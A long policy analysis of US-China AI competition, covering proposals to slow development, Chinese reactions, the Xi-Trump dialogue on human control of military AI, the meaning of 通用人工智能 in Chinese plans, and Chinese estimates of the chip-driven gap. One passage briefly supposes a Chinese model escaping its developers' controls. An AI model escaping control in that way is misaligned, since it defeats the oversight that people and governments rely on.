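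Whether a speed limit would preserve the American lead depends on what would happen without one. In the first section's example of two labs six months apart, the leader's AI is 2.8 times as capable as the follower's by month 21 if better AI speeds up research. A limit that held both labs to one doubling a year would keep the ratio at 1.4, so the follower would be better off with the limit. But if the follower was on course to cut its lag from six months to three, the same limit would keep the lag at six months, and the leader would benefit.

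The Chinese suspicion fits the second case. Ma argued that American companies had become nervous because Chinese models were improving so fast. Someone who expected an American lead to compound soon would have more reason to welcome a limit, provided it bound the Americans. A limit that covered only the world's most capable models could also let China catch up while American labs waited.

Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society Policy Institute told the Associated Press that Beijing would wonder what cooperation on frontier safety could look like while Washington restricted China's access to computing power. Amodei would answer that the chip controls keep the United States far enough ahead to slow down safely, but accepting that argument would require China to agree to stay behind.

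### Shared worries about safety

Some people in China share the fears behind the calls to slow down. Months before Amodei's essay, Zeng Yi had recommended going slower. Paul Triolo, who advises companies on technology policy, said in September that China's safety researchers were very concerned about cyberattacks, biological risks and loss of control, and that their discussions of these risks were sophisticated. He found the general public little interested in the idea that AI might threaten humanity's existence.

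State media also presented that idea to the public. Two days before Amodei's essay, Guangming Online carried a Global Times report (translated on David Cowhig's blog) about Anthropic researchers who feared that AI could destroy humanity within the decade. In October a programme by the state broadcaster CCTV, *世界周刊丨中美AI “拐点”？* (2026) ("World Weekly: a turning point for AI in China and the US?"), compared the threat from AI with that from nuclear weapons. It included the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton's argument that rivals can cooperate on preventing an AI takeover because no country wants one. The editors evidently thought the danger could be discussed with a Chinese audience, even though the Global Times had dismissed an American plan for dealing with it.

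### Lasting dominance as an American belief

That September, President Trump said, "Whoever wins AI, wins!" Several Chinese trade and policy scholars see this winner-takes-all view as a reflection of American attitudes. Li Yong of the China Association of International Trade told Qi that American politicians and technology companies see AI competition as the key to keeping American hegemony. Zhou Mi, who works at a research academy under China's commerce ministry, called it zero-sum thinking. "If someone else gets ahead, they think that country will push them down," he said. He thought this attitude was harmful because it splits the supply chain and makes it harder for large economies to coordinate.

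Li and Zhou discussed American motives. They did not address the technical argument that AI could speed up its own development, so it is unclear whether they think a lead could keep growing. Americans might want to remain dominant and also be right that the first country to reach AGI would be hard to catch.

Zhang Xiaorong, who directs a technology research institute in Beijing, called the proposed slowdown a way to "convert short-term tech leads into lasting institutional barriers". On this view, a lead in technology is temporary unless the leader gets to write the rules for everyone else. Anthropic argues nearly the reverse, that a lead can become lasting because of how AI research works. Zhang's view resembles Liang Wenfeng's belief that technical moats do not last, and it gives China a reason to fight over standards and regulation.

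Scholars who work on security have a different concern, existential risk. Xiao Qian is deputy director of the Center for International Security and Strategy (CISS) at Tsinghua University, one of China's best-known foreign policy institutes. In April 2025 Xiao argued that China and the United States should build trust and cooperate to "address the existential risks of AI". Such risks threaten both countries regardless of which one builds the dangerous system, so Xiao could hold this view whether or not a lead in AI compounds.

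Some people in China seem to fear what the winner of an AGI race could do. In a widely shared post, Shengyu Liu, an engineer at DeepSeek, compared Anthropic achieving advanced AI to Hitler getting the atomic bomb before the Allies. The comparison makes sense only if being first would give a company or country enormous power, at least for a while. Americans make a similar argument about China getting there first. Liu proposes making the most advanced AI cheap and open to everyone, which would prevent a monopoly but also make dangerous models impossible to recall. Liu is one engineer and does not speak for DeepSeek, let alone the government.

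The Global Times interviews are weak evidence of what Chinese scholars think in general. The newspaper was looking for replies to an American proposal that its editorial had already condemned. Specialists writing for Chinese officials might well take the possibility of a decisive lead more seriously than analysts speaking to an English-language newspaper.

### What Xi and Trump agreed

Xi and Trump discussed AI at three meetings in 2026. In Beijing in May, they agreed in principle to hold government talks on AI. In Washington in September, they set up a regular dialogue on AI's risks and benefits, with the next exchange due by November, and a channel for communicating about AI incidents. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports that both governments confirmed the channel. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz,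 2026) notes that neither the White House fact sheet nor other public details made clear what would count as an incident or what each side would have to tell the other.

The White House calls these talks the "Super Intelligence Dialogue", but the Trump administration uses "super intelligence" to mean all AI, so the talks are not specifically about superintelligence. The administration said both leaders had agreed to use the term, but Xi doesn't seem to have adopted it. Xinhua's Chinese readout of their next meeting uses 超级智能 (super intelligence) only for Trump's remarks and the usual 人工智能 (artificial intelligence) for Xi's.

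The next meeting took place in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026 and lasted about an hour. In a television interview the next day, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent gave the fullest American account of what the leaders said about AI. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) carries the Reuters report. The two accounts have little in common.

| Subject | Chinese readouts | Bessent's account |
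|---|---|---|
| Human control | Xi said the two countries should coordinate against AI's safety risks and keep AI under human control | The leaders agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions made with AI |
| Military AI | Not mentioned | AI should not act autonomously in major military actions |
| Competition | Not mentioned; Trump suggested cooperating more on farm products, energy and "super intelligence" | Competition continues, and American labs must keep their lead |
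| Chips | Not mentioned | Restrictions stay, including on renting chips in overseas data centres |
| Follow-up | A plan for a stable relationship in general | No details on how the military rule would work |

The Chinese readout presents Xi's sentence on human control as a proposal, not an agreement between the leaders. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), the shorter official version in English, includes that sentence but leaves out Trump's suggestion about super intelligence. Neither version confirms the agreement that Bessent called a major achievement of the trip.

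Beijing has confirmed a similar commitment before. In November 2024 Xi and President Biden agreed that humans, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons, and CCTV repeated this in its October 2026 programme. So China's leaders have no general objection to stating such commitments in public. They may not have regarded the Shenzhen exchange as a formal agreement, or officials may have cut it from a short readout. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) points out that neither side has explained how the arrangement would work.

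Even Bessent gave it in two forms. In the first, humans are involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes, which could include choosing a single target or analyzing a photograph. In the second, no major military operation starts without a human being involved, which could still allow a great deal of automation below the level of a major operation.

A case in CCTV's programme shows that people working with AI may not prevent a mistake until someone takes a second, careful look. Citing CNN, the broadcaster reported that an American military analyst's chatbot had wrongly identified a merchant ship's cargo as nuclear material. Forces were preparing to board the ship when an officer looked at the report again and found that AI had helped to write it.

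Nothing in either government's account would slow AI development, limit the size of a training run or restrict AI that improves itself. The leaders also disagreed about international rules. Chinese officials say they want global governance, but Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) reports that Trump warned in Shenzhen that regulation could hamper innovation. Trump's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, had said after the September summit that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance", according to Stan's *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (2026).

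### Racing, and willingness to accept limits

Three claims about China need separate evidence: that it is racing, that it wants to look as if it isn't, and that it would accept limits on AI if both sides could verify them. People often treat these as a single claim.

China is competing in AI for industrial and national strength. Xi wants an early advantage, domestically made chips and a leading place in technology by 2035. George Chen of the consultancy The Asia Group says that Xi sees AI as a once-in-a-lifetime chance to change the technological balance of power, and that China won't ask for American permission to speed up or slow down. The competition would be a race to AGI in the American sense only if Chinese leaders believed that whoever reached AGI first would stay ahead, and they have not said in public that they believe this.

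There is plenty of evidence that Beijing wants to look like the side that isn't racing. Officials repeat the message to foreign audiences, and the Global Times contrasts China's open models with American attempts at monopoly. This appeals to developing countries and makes export controls look selfish. The message could still be sincere, since a government that expects AI to spread like electricity would see little point in racing.

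There is much less evidence for the third claim. MIRI's list shows that Chinese officials have endorsed human control, a "stop button" and international rules, but none of these statements commits China to let foreigners inspect its data centres or test its models. To verify a limit, the two governments would have to define what they were limiting, perhaps the computing power in a training run or a dangerous ability such as hacking, and then find a way to detect cheating. Triolo said before the September summit that the two governments did not yet agree on which models to test or how, and that any agreement was "a long way" off. Qiushi's preference for starting with less sensitive subjects would delay such talks further.

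Countries in a race can still accept limits. The United States and the Soviet Union set up their hotline in 1963, during an arms race, a precedent that CCTV presented with approval. A country that feared losing might even want limits more than one that expected to win. China has a record of refusing to let others set its rules, which makes an agreement on AI less likely, but it has also warned about loss of control, which is a reason to want one.

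Nobody has yet made Beijing an offer that would show which matters more. Trump opposes international controls, and Amodei's proposal came with chip restrictions that China would reject whatever it thought about AI. A better test would be an offer of the same limit and inspections for both countries, with no new restrictions on Chinese chips. A smaller test could come sooner through the incident channel. If a Chinese lab found that one of its models had escaped its controls, Beijing would have to decide whether to tell Washington.

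## Whether official texts reveal what leaders believe

Some analysts think Beijing is pursuing AGI, and others think it mainly wants useful applications. They often quote the same official sentences, and they disagree partly about how to translate one term, 通用人工智能 (tongyong rengong zhineng), which combines 通用, meaning "general" or "general-purpose", with the usual word for AI. The term appears in the State Council's AI plan of 2017, in the readout of a Politburo meeting in April 2023 and in the 15th Five-Year Plan of March 2026.

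The term began as a Chinese name for AGI. William Hannas and Huey-Meei Chang of CSET, interviewed by Kuo in *Chinese Artificial General Intelligence Myths and Misinformation*, credited it to the researcher Pei Wang. They said that Chinese authors use it interchangeably with the English term and often put "AGI" in brackets after it. But in their 2022 study, Hannas and colleagues had preferred the translation "general AI". In the hundreds of Chinese documents they examined, the term covered any search for more broadly capable AI, whether or not it would match human intelligence. Both findings can be right, because an author can write "AGI" without having a human-level threshold in mind. Readers have to work out the meaning from context.

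### The 2017 plan

The State Council's plan uses the term once, in a box listing eight topics for basic research. The first, on big data, ends with 数据驱动的通用人工智能数学模型与理论. DigiChina's *Full Translation* (2017) translates this as "data-driven common AI data models and theories", although 数学模型 means "mathematical models". The Jamestown Foundation's China Brief article *AGI Has Quietly Become Central to Beijing’s AI Strategy*, which traces Beijing's interest in AGI back to 2017, translates it as "data-driven general artificial intelligence mathematical models and theory".

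"General-purpose AI" fits best. Elsewhere in the Chinese text, 通用 describes software, chips, computing architectures and technical standards, and always means "common" or "general-purpose". Human-level AI would also be out of place at the end of a list of data methods, and none of the plan's goals for 2020, 2025 or 2030 mentions it. The Jamestown article quotes the phrase as evidence of an early interest in AGI but then says, inconsistently, that policy in 2017 and 2018 did not use the term 通用人工智能.

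The 2017 plan was still ambitious. Its drafters wanted "hybrid" intelligence, which combines people and machines, to approach or exceed the human level in learning and thinking. That passage is better evidence of their ambitions than the six Chinese characters in a box.

### The Politburo meeting of April 2023

In late April 2023, five months after OpenAI released ChatGPT, the Politburo held its quarterly meeting on the economy. The readout included the phrase 要重视通用人工智能发展, followed by calls to build an environment for innovation and to guard against risks. Heide writes in *Beijing Policy Interest in General Artificial Intelligence is Growing* that this was the first Politburo readout to promote the development of 通用人工智能.

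Heide translates the phrase as "importance should be attached to the development of general artificial intelligence", and notes that the term can also mean AGI or general-purpose AI. Jiang and Feng reported in the South China Morning Post (SCMP) that China must "pay attention to the development of AGI". A later SCMP article used "attach importance to", which is closer to the Chinese because 重视 means treating something as important, not just watching it.

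ChinaTalk's *Xi Talks AGI + The UK's S&T Policy Renaissance* also took the term to mean AGI, and asked what would have to happen before China could declare that it had achieved AGI, which the Politburo had not specified. Economic Daily, a state newspaper, defined the term as an AI system with universality, autonomy, creativity and the ability to learn. That definition does not compare AI with people, and an enthusiast could have claimed that ChatGPT had all four qualities.

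Officials' next steps suggest that they were thinking mostly of large models. Within weeks, Beijing's city government issued measures to promote 通用人工智能. Heide reports that the city called computing power an urgent need and planned to subsidise it through Alibaba's cloud business and a local supercomputing centre. The city also recruited nine initial partners to supply training data.

Others in China have used the term for products that already exist. In June 2024 China Electronics News (2024) announced that AI had entered a stage of 通用人工智能 "represented by large models". A report on the "通用人工智能 industry" by CCID (2025), a state think tank, gives market figures for large language models. The term cannot mean human-level AI in that report, because human-level AI does not exist yet and has no sales to measure.

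However, the Jamestown article notes that Beijing's measures also called for "exploring new paths" (探索新路径) to 通用人工智能 through embodied and brain-inspired systems. Here officials seem to mean something that nobody has built. The same officials could evidently use the term for both today's large models and a more distant goal.

### The Five-Year Plan of March 2026

The national drafters used very similar words three years later. The plan's section on models and algorithms includes two sentences that are best read together:

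| Chinese | Literal meaning | How it treats the technology |
|---|---|---|
| 鼓励多模态、智能体、具身智能、群体智能等技术创新 | Encourage innovation in multimodal AI, agents, embodied AI, swarm intelligence and so on | As several promising fields, with no favourite |
| 探索通用人工智能发展路径 | Explore 通用人工智能 development paths | As something whose route is still unsettled |
| 推动通用大模型和行业专用模型同步发展 | Promote general-purpose large models and industry-specific models in parallel | As existing products that need further development |

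Qian quotes a translation that reads "explore pathways toward the development of Artificial General Intelligence". A post on the forum LessWrong, *China declares AGI development to be a part of 5-year plan*, gives the phrase as "explore development paths for general artificial intelligence". The Chinese has no preposition, so the translator has to choose one, and that choice matters as much as the choice of noun. "Toward" implies a destination China has not reached, while "for" could describe a technology that exists and might develop in several directions.

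Qian argues that "general-purpose AI" was a safe translation of 通用人工智能 in 2017 but no longer is, because the drafters now list general-purpose large models (通用大模型) separately. If 通用人工智能 just meant such models, the drafters would be asking China to look for a route to them in one sentence and to promote them alongside industry-specific models in the next. The sentences make more sense if the first is about AGI.

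通用人工智能 probably means AGI here, or at least AI much more general than today's, because the drafters would hardly need to explore paths to a category that is already full of products. But the term could also mean a broad category that includes robots and agents as well as large models. A few words later, in 通用大模型, 通用 plainly means "general-purpose", because the drafters contrast these models with industry-specific ones, and they could have meant the same by it in 通用人工智能. They do not define the term or say how capable such AI would have to be.

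### Three explanations for the same sentence

Even if the drafters did mean AGI, it is unclear why they included it. One possibility is that China's leaders expect AGI soon. In that case, the sentence would be a public sign of a much bigger effort, and foreign governments reassured by AI Plus would be making a serious mistake.

Leaders may also be unsure about AGI and want to keep the option of pursuing it. The sentence lets ministries and laboratories work on several routes without committing the state to any of them. China would lose little if AGI turned out to be far away, and would already have people and projects in place if it turned out to be near.

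The drafters may instead have adopted scientists' vocabulary, in which case the sentence is better evidence of who has access to drafters than of what Xi Jinping expects. Qian finds close parallels between the plan and earlier remarks by scientists. Zhang Yaqin had linked swarms of agents to collective intelligence (群体智能) in a 2025 speech on AGI, and Zhou Bowen had argued in 2024 for combining general and specialist models. Officials sometimes mention scientists' projects by name. According to a brochure from Zhu Songchun's institute, the Beijing government's work report for 2024 included Tong Tong, the institute's virtual girl.

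But the drafters could have taken some of these ideas from earlier policy rather than from Zhang's speech. 群体智能 was already a major theme of the 2017 plan. According to the Jamestown article, the industry ministry had also told officials in June 2025 to plan for general and industry-specific models together. Scientists may have influenced the ministry, but by 2026 the idea had become ordinary bureaucratic language.

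Bureaucrats also have interests of their own. DigiChina's translators gave different explanations of the 2017 plan in *AI Policy and China*. One was that the plan was a legacy of central planning and "not a moonshot", and another was that it was a bureaucratic manoeuvre by the people who wrote it.

An example with made-up numbers shows why the sentence can't settle the matter. Suppose a reader initially considers the three explanations equally likely. Suppose also that drafters would include such a sentence 90% of the time if leaders expected AGI soon, and 80% of the time under either of the other explanations. After reading it, the reader should raise the probability that leaders expect AGI soon from 33% to only 36%.

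Suppose instead the reader learns that Beijing has ordered state computing centres to reserve most of their chips for a single AGI project. If leaders had a 40% chance of giving this order when they expected AGI soon and a 5% chance otherwise, the probability that they expect AGI soon would rise to 80%. The order is far more informative because leaders who did not expect AGI soon would be unlikely to give it.

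The length of the plan's passage on AGI doesn't show what leaders believe either. In DigiChina's *Forum* (2026) on the plan, Martin Chorzempa of the Peterson Institute counted 52 mentions of AI, up from six in the previous Five-Year Plan. AGI gets less than half a sentence in about 140 pages. The LessWrong post concluded that the drafters probably did not understand what AGI would mean. But drafters who understood the idea and doubted it might also have written that little, as might drafters who believed in it and didn't want to say so. Johanna Costigan, a writer who took part in the forum, found official signals about AGI very sparse but thought it equally telling that there were any.

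### Other ways to misread official texts

A readout is an edited summary, so its editors may leave out things a leader said. The January 2026 readout, for example, left out Xi's warning about technology running out of control.

The April 2025 readout did not mention AGI or superintelligence, but this is weak evidence that Xi had no interest in them, and equally weak evidence of a secret programme. In DigiChina's forum on that session, Helen Toner took the omission as a sign that Chinese leaders did not want to focus on these topics. However, she also noticed that the readout did not mention large language models, generative AI or agents. Xi had met DeepSeek's founder about two months earlier, so he certainly knew about language models, and the readout still left them out.

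Readers also have to consider a text's authority. An industry newspaper's announcement that the age of 通用人工智能 has begun does not commit the government to anything. A Five-Year Plan is more important than the 2017 AI plan because it sets priorities for the whole state. According to the discussion under the LessWrong post, it also usually affects which provincial leaders the Party promotes. But Paul Triolo, in DigiChina's forum on the plan, regards modern five-year plans as high-level guidance that leaves Beijing free to decide how to carry it out. A draft has less authority than the final plan. NPC Observer's *15th Five Year Plan Draft* (2026), a copy of the version that went before China's legislature, carries a notice that only the text the legislature approves and Xinhua publishes is authoritative.

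Laboratories have good reason to describe their work in the government's terms. Qian found that the state-backed Shanghai Innovation Institute presented its system for discovering new AI architectures as work on "agentic capability" (能动性) that served the adoption targets of AI Plus. The project also fed records of agents' tool use back into training, which the institute called a "self-evolving closed loop" (自进化闭环). An analyst who counted AI Plus projects as evidence that China cares only about applications would misclassify this one.

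The Jamestown article may make the opposite mistake. It treats two contests of December 2023 as evidence that AGI was spreading through local policy. One, in Inner Mongolia, attracted more than 120 companies, and the other, in Anhui, more than 300 project teams. But both were contests for "innovation and application" of 通用人工智能. Some winners in Anhui could get large subsidies if they set up locally, so a company that wanted a subsidy for a chatbot had good reason to enter.

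Official translations can mislead foreign readers. In April 2025 Xi called AI an "international public good" (国际公共产品) in CSET's (2025) translation, but Xinhua's English report used "global public good". Scott Singer took the word "global" as a direct borrowing from an international statement on AI safety. ChinaTalk calls such an influence plausible but notes that Xi actually said "international" and was talking about the benefits of AI, while the earlier statement described AI safety as a public good.

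ChinaTalk's more cynical reading is that Xi was offering developing countries a good deal if they worked with China. Even if that reading is wrong, the passage was partly diplomacy, so it is better evidence of how Beijing wants to appear to those countries than of what it expects AI to become.

Translators and analysts also choose which lines to quote and how strongly to word them. The Jamestown article translates the first half of Xi's call to the Politburo in April 2025, 占领先机、赢得优势, as "seize the decisive opportunity". Nothing in the Chinese corresponds to "decisive", and the article later translates the same phrase as "gaining the upper hand and securing an advantage". A reader who saw only the first version might think Xi had endorsed the idea of a decisive lead.

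Western readers can miss Chinese work on self-improving AI, such as MiniMax's automated coding, because they search for the terms Silicon Valley uses. This is less of a problem since Zhipu began raising money explicitly for "recursive self-improvement", but a company can still automate its research without giving the work a name.

Familiar terms can also mislead. Xi said in April 2025 that AI should lead a "paradigm shift" in science, and American AI companies use the same phrase for leaps in what their models can do. Costigan found it used in that sense in one passage of a recent People's Daily article and for the upgrading of traditional industries in another. Elsewhere she found it in a discussion of administrative law.

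### How to weigh such evidence

Four kinds of evidence are more useful than a single striking line.

The first is repetition in high-level texts. According to China Electronics News, the phrase 深化拓展"人工智能+" ("deepen and expand AI Plus") first appeared at the Central Economic Work Conference in December 2025. The government repeated it in its March 2026 work report and in the Five-Year Plan. Three appearances in four months show that this is settled policy, but they don't count as three independent opinions, because officials are supposed to repeat an agreed phrase.

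Changes in fixed wording matter because drafters copy so much from earlier texts. One example is the new prominence of applications in the April 2025 readout. The wording on 通用人工智能 has also changed, from attaching importance to its development in 2023 to exploring paths in 2026. It is hard to say which is stronger. "Explore" sounds more like a search for something new, but it is also a cautious verb. The Five-Year Plan uses it for questions the state has not settled, such as who owns what an AI produces. By contrast, the plan calls for AI Plus to be "fully implemented" (全面实施) and for China to seize the commanding heights in the industrial application of AI.

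Budgets show what a government will give up for a goal, provided the money is for something specific. Triolo reports that some large Chinese banks were aiming to increase lending to innovative companies by around 30%. That is a sign of serious support for technology, but the loans could go to a humanoid robot maker as easily as to an AGI laboratory. Beijing's 2023 plan to subsidise computing power for large-model developers was more revealing, because it specified both what was in short supply and who would get help.

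Orders to officials are informative about what leaders believe when someone can fail to carry them out. The State Council's AI Plus target of over 90% adoption by 2030 is one such order, whereas nobody can miss a target for exploring paths. Chongqing Municipal Government's *重庆市“十五五”人工智能发展规划（2026—2030年）* (2026) ("Chongqing's AI development plan for the 15th Five-Year Plan period") repeats the adoption target and adds one of its own, a core AI industry worth more than 250 billion yuan.

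| Evidence | AI Plus | 通用人工智能 |
|---|---|---|
| Repetition | Same phrase in three top-level texts between December 2025 and March 2026 | A Politburo readout in 2023 and the Five-Year Plan almost three years later |
| Fixed wording | "Deepen and expand"; "fully implement" | From "attach importance to" to "explore paths" |
| Budget | Pilot bases and support for computing, with no single total | No sum attached to the sentence, though projects could share the computing support |
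| Orders to officials | Numerical targets for 2027 and 2030, which local governments have adopted | No number, deadline or responsible ministry in the sentence |

By these standards, spreading AI is a firm public priority and AGI is an approved subject for research. The comparison is slightly biased against AGI, because it is easier to set a target for adoption than for a discovery, and a government that wanted to surprise its rivals would not publish a target for it. A later plan would signal a stronger commitment to AGI if it replaced "explore" (探索) with "accelerate" (加快), put a named ministry in charge and set aside money for the work. If the premier's work report and provincial plans then repeated the wording, it would be hard to argue that drafters had only borrowed it from scientists.

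## Chinese estimates of the American lead and of the limits set by chips

Chinese officials rarely put a number on the American lead in AI, but the people who build China's models have done so several times since 2024. They don't all measure the same thing, and their optimism has varied from one new model to the next, but most of them blame the gap on a shortage of chips.

### A fourfold handicap in 2024

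In his July 2024 interview, which ChinaTalk translated, Liang Wenfeng estimated that the best Chinese labs might need twice as much computing power as the best foreign ones to get the same result, because their model designs and training methods were less efficient. He thought they might also get less out of their data, and so need twice as much of it and twice the computing power to process it.

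The two handicaps multiply. If an American lab can train a model in a month on 1,000 chips, a Chinese lab with a less efficient design needs 2,000 chips to process the same data in that time, and 4,000 if it has to process twice as much. Any shortage of chips widens the gap further. If the Chinese lab had only 100 chips, a tenth as many as the American lab, the training would take 40 months. Liang said that bans on shipments of advanced chips were DeepSeek's problem, and that money never had been.

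DeepSeek has since found ways to use much less computation. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) reports that V4-Pro, when working with a million tokens of text, needs 27% as much computation per token as V3.2. This figure compares two DeepSeek models and covers running them, not training them, so it can't show whether the fourfold gap with American labs has closed. Liang sounds more confident than he did. In Momentum Works' transcript of his May 2026 investor meeting, he says Chinese costs should be lower than American ones because labs with plenty of chips have never had to learn to economise.

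### Warnings in the winter of 2025–26

DeepSeek's paper *DeepSeek-V3.2* (December 2025) said that closed models were improving faster than open ones and that the gap between them "appears to be widening". The open models it cited were all Chinese and the closed ones all American, so this was in effect a comparison between the two countries. DeepSeek's researchers thought developers of open models put too little computing power into post-training, the stage in which a model already trained on a huge body of text is trained on particular tasks. They also admitted that V3.2 had less world knowledge than the leading closed models because DeepSeek had used less computation to train it.

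On 10 January 2026 several of China's leading developers met in Beijing at AGI-Next, a summit hosted by Zhipu and Tsinghua University. ChinaTalk's *The All-Star Chinese AI Conversation of 2026* gives an abridged transcript in English. Tang Jie, Zhipu's founder, warned that recent open releases might have led people to think China had overtaken America. He said the gap "might still be widening", because most American models are closed.

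The moderator, Li Guangmi, asked how likely it was that a Chinese company would lead the world in AI in three to five years. Justin Lin (Lin Junyang), who led work on Alibaba's Qwen models, called this a dangerous question because speakers at such events are not supposed to be discouraging. Pressed for a number, he said 20%, which he called already very optimistic. The Decoder's *Chinese AI industry admits US remains ahead for now* reported his answer as less than 20%, but the transcript gives 20%.

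Yao Shunyu, a Tencent researcher who used to work at OpenAI, thought the probability was "quite high", though he gave no figure. He said Chinese engineers quickly reproduce whatever others have shown to be possible, and often improve on it. But he doubted that enough of them would take risks on unproven ideas, such as models that keep learning. His argument is a good reason to expect China to follow closely. He thought that to lead, China would also need its own lithography machines, which print the circuits on chips, and more business customers willing to pay for AI.

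The speakers wanted more resources, which gave them some reason to stress the gap. Li ended the panel by calling for more capital and computing power for Chinese AGI. But Lin's low odds did not help Alibaba's reputation, and DeepSeek's researchers had reached a similar view in a technical paper a month earlier.

### Kimi K3 and the optimism of mid-2026

Views of the American lead changed in July 2026, when Moonshot released Kimi K3. The testing firm Artificial Analysis ranked it behind only Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, according to the Flanders-China Chamber of Commerce's *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S.* Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, wrote that K3 had overturned the conventional wisdom that the best Chinese models were six to eight months behind.

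Zhou Li (2026) made the optimistic Chinese case in the September essay *从技术变革到全球治理，人工智能的发展态势与秩序构建* ("From technological change to global governance: trends in AI and the building of order"), arguing that the gap at the frontier "continues to narrow" (持续收窄). Zhou gave three examples. K3 ranked fourth of 189 models overall on Artificial Analysis and first in a web coding test. The full version of DeepSeek's V4 Pro, released in August, scored close to the best closed models on a software engineering test. Zhipu's GLM-5.3 beat GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's Mythos 5 on a test of finding security flaws.

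These results show that Chinese models can match or beat American ones at particular tasks. They are weaker evidence about the overall gap, because Zhou picked tests on which each model did well. K3's overall ranking is better evidence, but it was soon out of date. According to *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1 and Kimi K3* (2026), Anthropic released Claude Opus 5 within days, and it went straight to the top of the same index. The Decoder considered the size of the gap unclear even when K3 was released.

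Moonshot's engineers were more cautious than their admirers. According to *Dissecting the Kimi K3 Technical Report*, a commentary, they argued that most open models had stayed at around a trillion parameters while developers worked on post-training, and that if this continued, open models would become more alike and fall further behind the best closed ones. Moonshot built a model with 2.8 trillion parameters for this reason.

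### Three months or eighteen?

Liang gave his latest estimates in May, but they became public only in the week after K3's release. Zhang's *DeepSeek Founder Says China's Biggest AI Gap With US Is Computing Resources* cites unconfirmed minutes of the investor meeting, in which DeepSeek put itself 12 to 18 months behind the leading American companies, with about a twentieth of their computing power. In the longer text in Wu (2026), *Revisiting Liang Wenfeng's Four-Hour Transcript From a 2030 Vantage Point*, Liang mentions 6 to 12 months, 12 to 18 months and two years in close succession, so he was evidently giving investors only a rough idea.

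DeepSeek's researchers suggested a much shorter lag, of three to six months, in their paper on V4. They based this on standard reasoning tests, in which the model beat GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.0 Pro but fell slightly short of GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. This comparison is narrower than Liang's, and V4 was further behind in tests of knowledge.

Liang may also have been thinking about model size. He said the largest American models use about 800 billion parameters for each token, compared with tens of billions in China's best. DeepSeek's V4-Pro uses 49 billion, about a sixteenth of the American figure, and K3 uses roughly 104 billion by Zhou's figures, about an eighth.

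| When | Who | Estimate | What it compares |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2024 | Liang Wenfeng | Four times the computing power | Cost of reaching the same result |
| December 2025 | DeepSeek researchers | Gap seems to be widening | Open and closed models |
| January 2026 | Tang Jie | Gap may be widening | Chinese and American models |
| January 2026 | Justin Lin | 20% chance of a Chinese leader | Companies in three to five years |
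| May 2026 | Liang Wenfeng | 12–18 months, though he also gave other figures | DeepSeek or China and the American leaders |
| June 2026 | DeepSeek researchers | 3–6 months | Public models, on reasoning tests |
| September 2026 | Zhou Li | Gap is narrowing | Public models, on selected tests |

Li Guangmi said at AGI-Next that the computing power of each leading AI company grows about tenfold a year, which helps explain how a shortage of chips might turn into a lag in months. At that rate, a company with a twentieth of the leader's computing power has as much as the leader had 16 months earlier, which is close to the lag Liang described to his investors. To be only six months behind, it would need about a third of the leader's computing power, and to be three months behind, more than half. Liang aimed to cut the lag to six months and then three, with more than a twentieth of American computing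 power but still only a fraction of it.

This rule of thumb assumes that both sides use their chips equally well, and it depends heavily on Li's growth rate. If computing power grows only fourfold a year, having a twentieth of America's computing power means a lag of 26 months. At either rate, the lag stays constant as long as both sides' computing power grows equally fast. A shortage of chips can therefore keep China behind without lengthening the lag. The lag would grow only if American computing power grew faster than Chinese, or if American labs got more research out of each chip.

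### The models that outsiders cannot test

The model comparisons above include only models that people outside the labs can use. Suppose an American lab finishes a model in January, uses it internally and releases it in June. A Chinese lab finishes an equally capable model in August and releases it immediately. Outsiders see a gap of two months, but the American researchers had their model seven months before the Chinese researchers had theirs.

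Some commentators suspect that American labs keep finished models in reserve to respond when a rival catches up. The timing of Claude Opus 5's release fits this theory, but *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1 and Kimi K3* finds no public evidence that confirms it. A lab may also hold a model back because it is expensive to run or because the lab doubts its safety. *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release* (2026), an Axios article from November, reported that both companies held models far more powerful than their public ones. Chinese labs may have unreleased models too, but those that publish their weights soon after training have less time to use a better model than everyone else has.

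Unreleased models are especially important for a compounding lead, because a lab can use its best model for research even if it doesn't sell access to it. A ranking of public models could show China catching up while the gap between the models that labs use for research was growing.

Tests can also mislead in other ways. Yao said at AGI-Next that Chinese developers focus too much on leaderboards, and that Claude is one of the most useful models for programmers even though it may not rank first. Liang would compare models only at the same cost, as one compares cars at the same price. That comparison is fair for customers and makes Chinese models look better, but it is less relevant to a race for self-improving AI, in which a lab might gladly pay far more for a model that is slightly better at research.

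### Experiments and customers compete for chips

Before a model's final training run, researchers test many new designs and training methods against the old ones and discard most of what they try. At AGI-Next, Lin said that American computing power might be 10 to 100 times greater than China's overall. He added that OpenAI and others put a huge amount of their computing power into research on the next generation of models, while Alibaba used most of its own just to meet delivery requirements.

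This can make the gap in computing power for research much larger than the gap in chips. For example, an American lab might have 100 units of computing power and use 60 for research, while a Chinese lab has 10 and uses 2. The American lab would then have ten times as much computing power overall but thirty times as much for research.

Moonshot also ran short of capacity after K3's success, and within days it had to stop accepting new subscribers. Somaia, a commentator quoted by The Decoder, thinks a small lab with good taste can make a frontier model with less computing power, "even if it can't afford to serve one". Turning customers away protects research, but the company loses both revenue that could pay for more chips and the experience that Yang Jianlei and others expect to improve Chinese AI.

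Automating research would make computing power even more valuable. In his notes on Liang's remarks, Wu points out that an AI agent may suggest ten times as many experiments, but a lab without ten times as many chips can't run them all. The agent can still help by finding bugs, ruling out bad ideas and reducing the computing power each experiment needs.

Chinese researchers often work around the chip shortage with small experiments. Lin recalled that his team could not run every test on a model with 7 billion parameters, so it built one with 1.8 billion. This works as long as the results carry over to larger models. If they usually do, the shortage matters less for China, and one of the main obstacles to an intelligence explosion driven by better software is also weaker.

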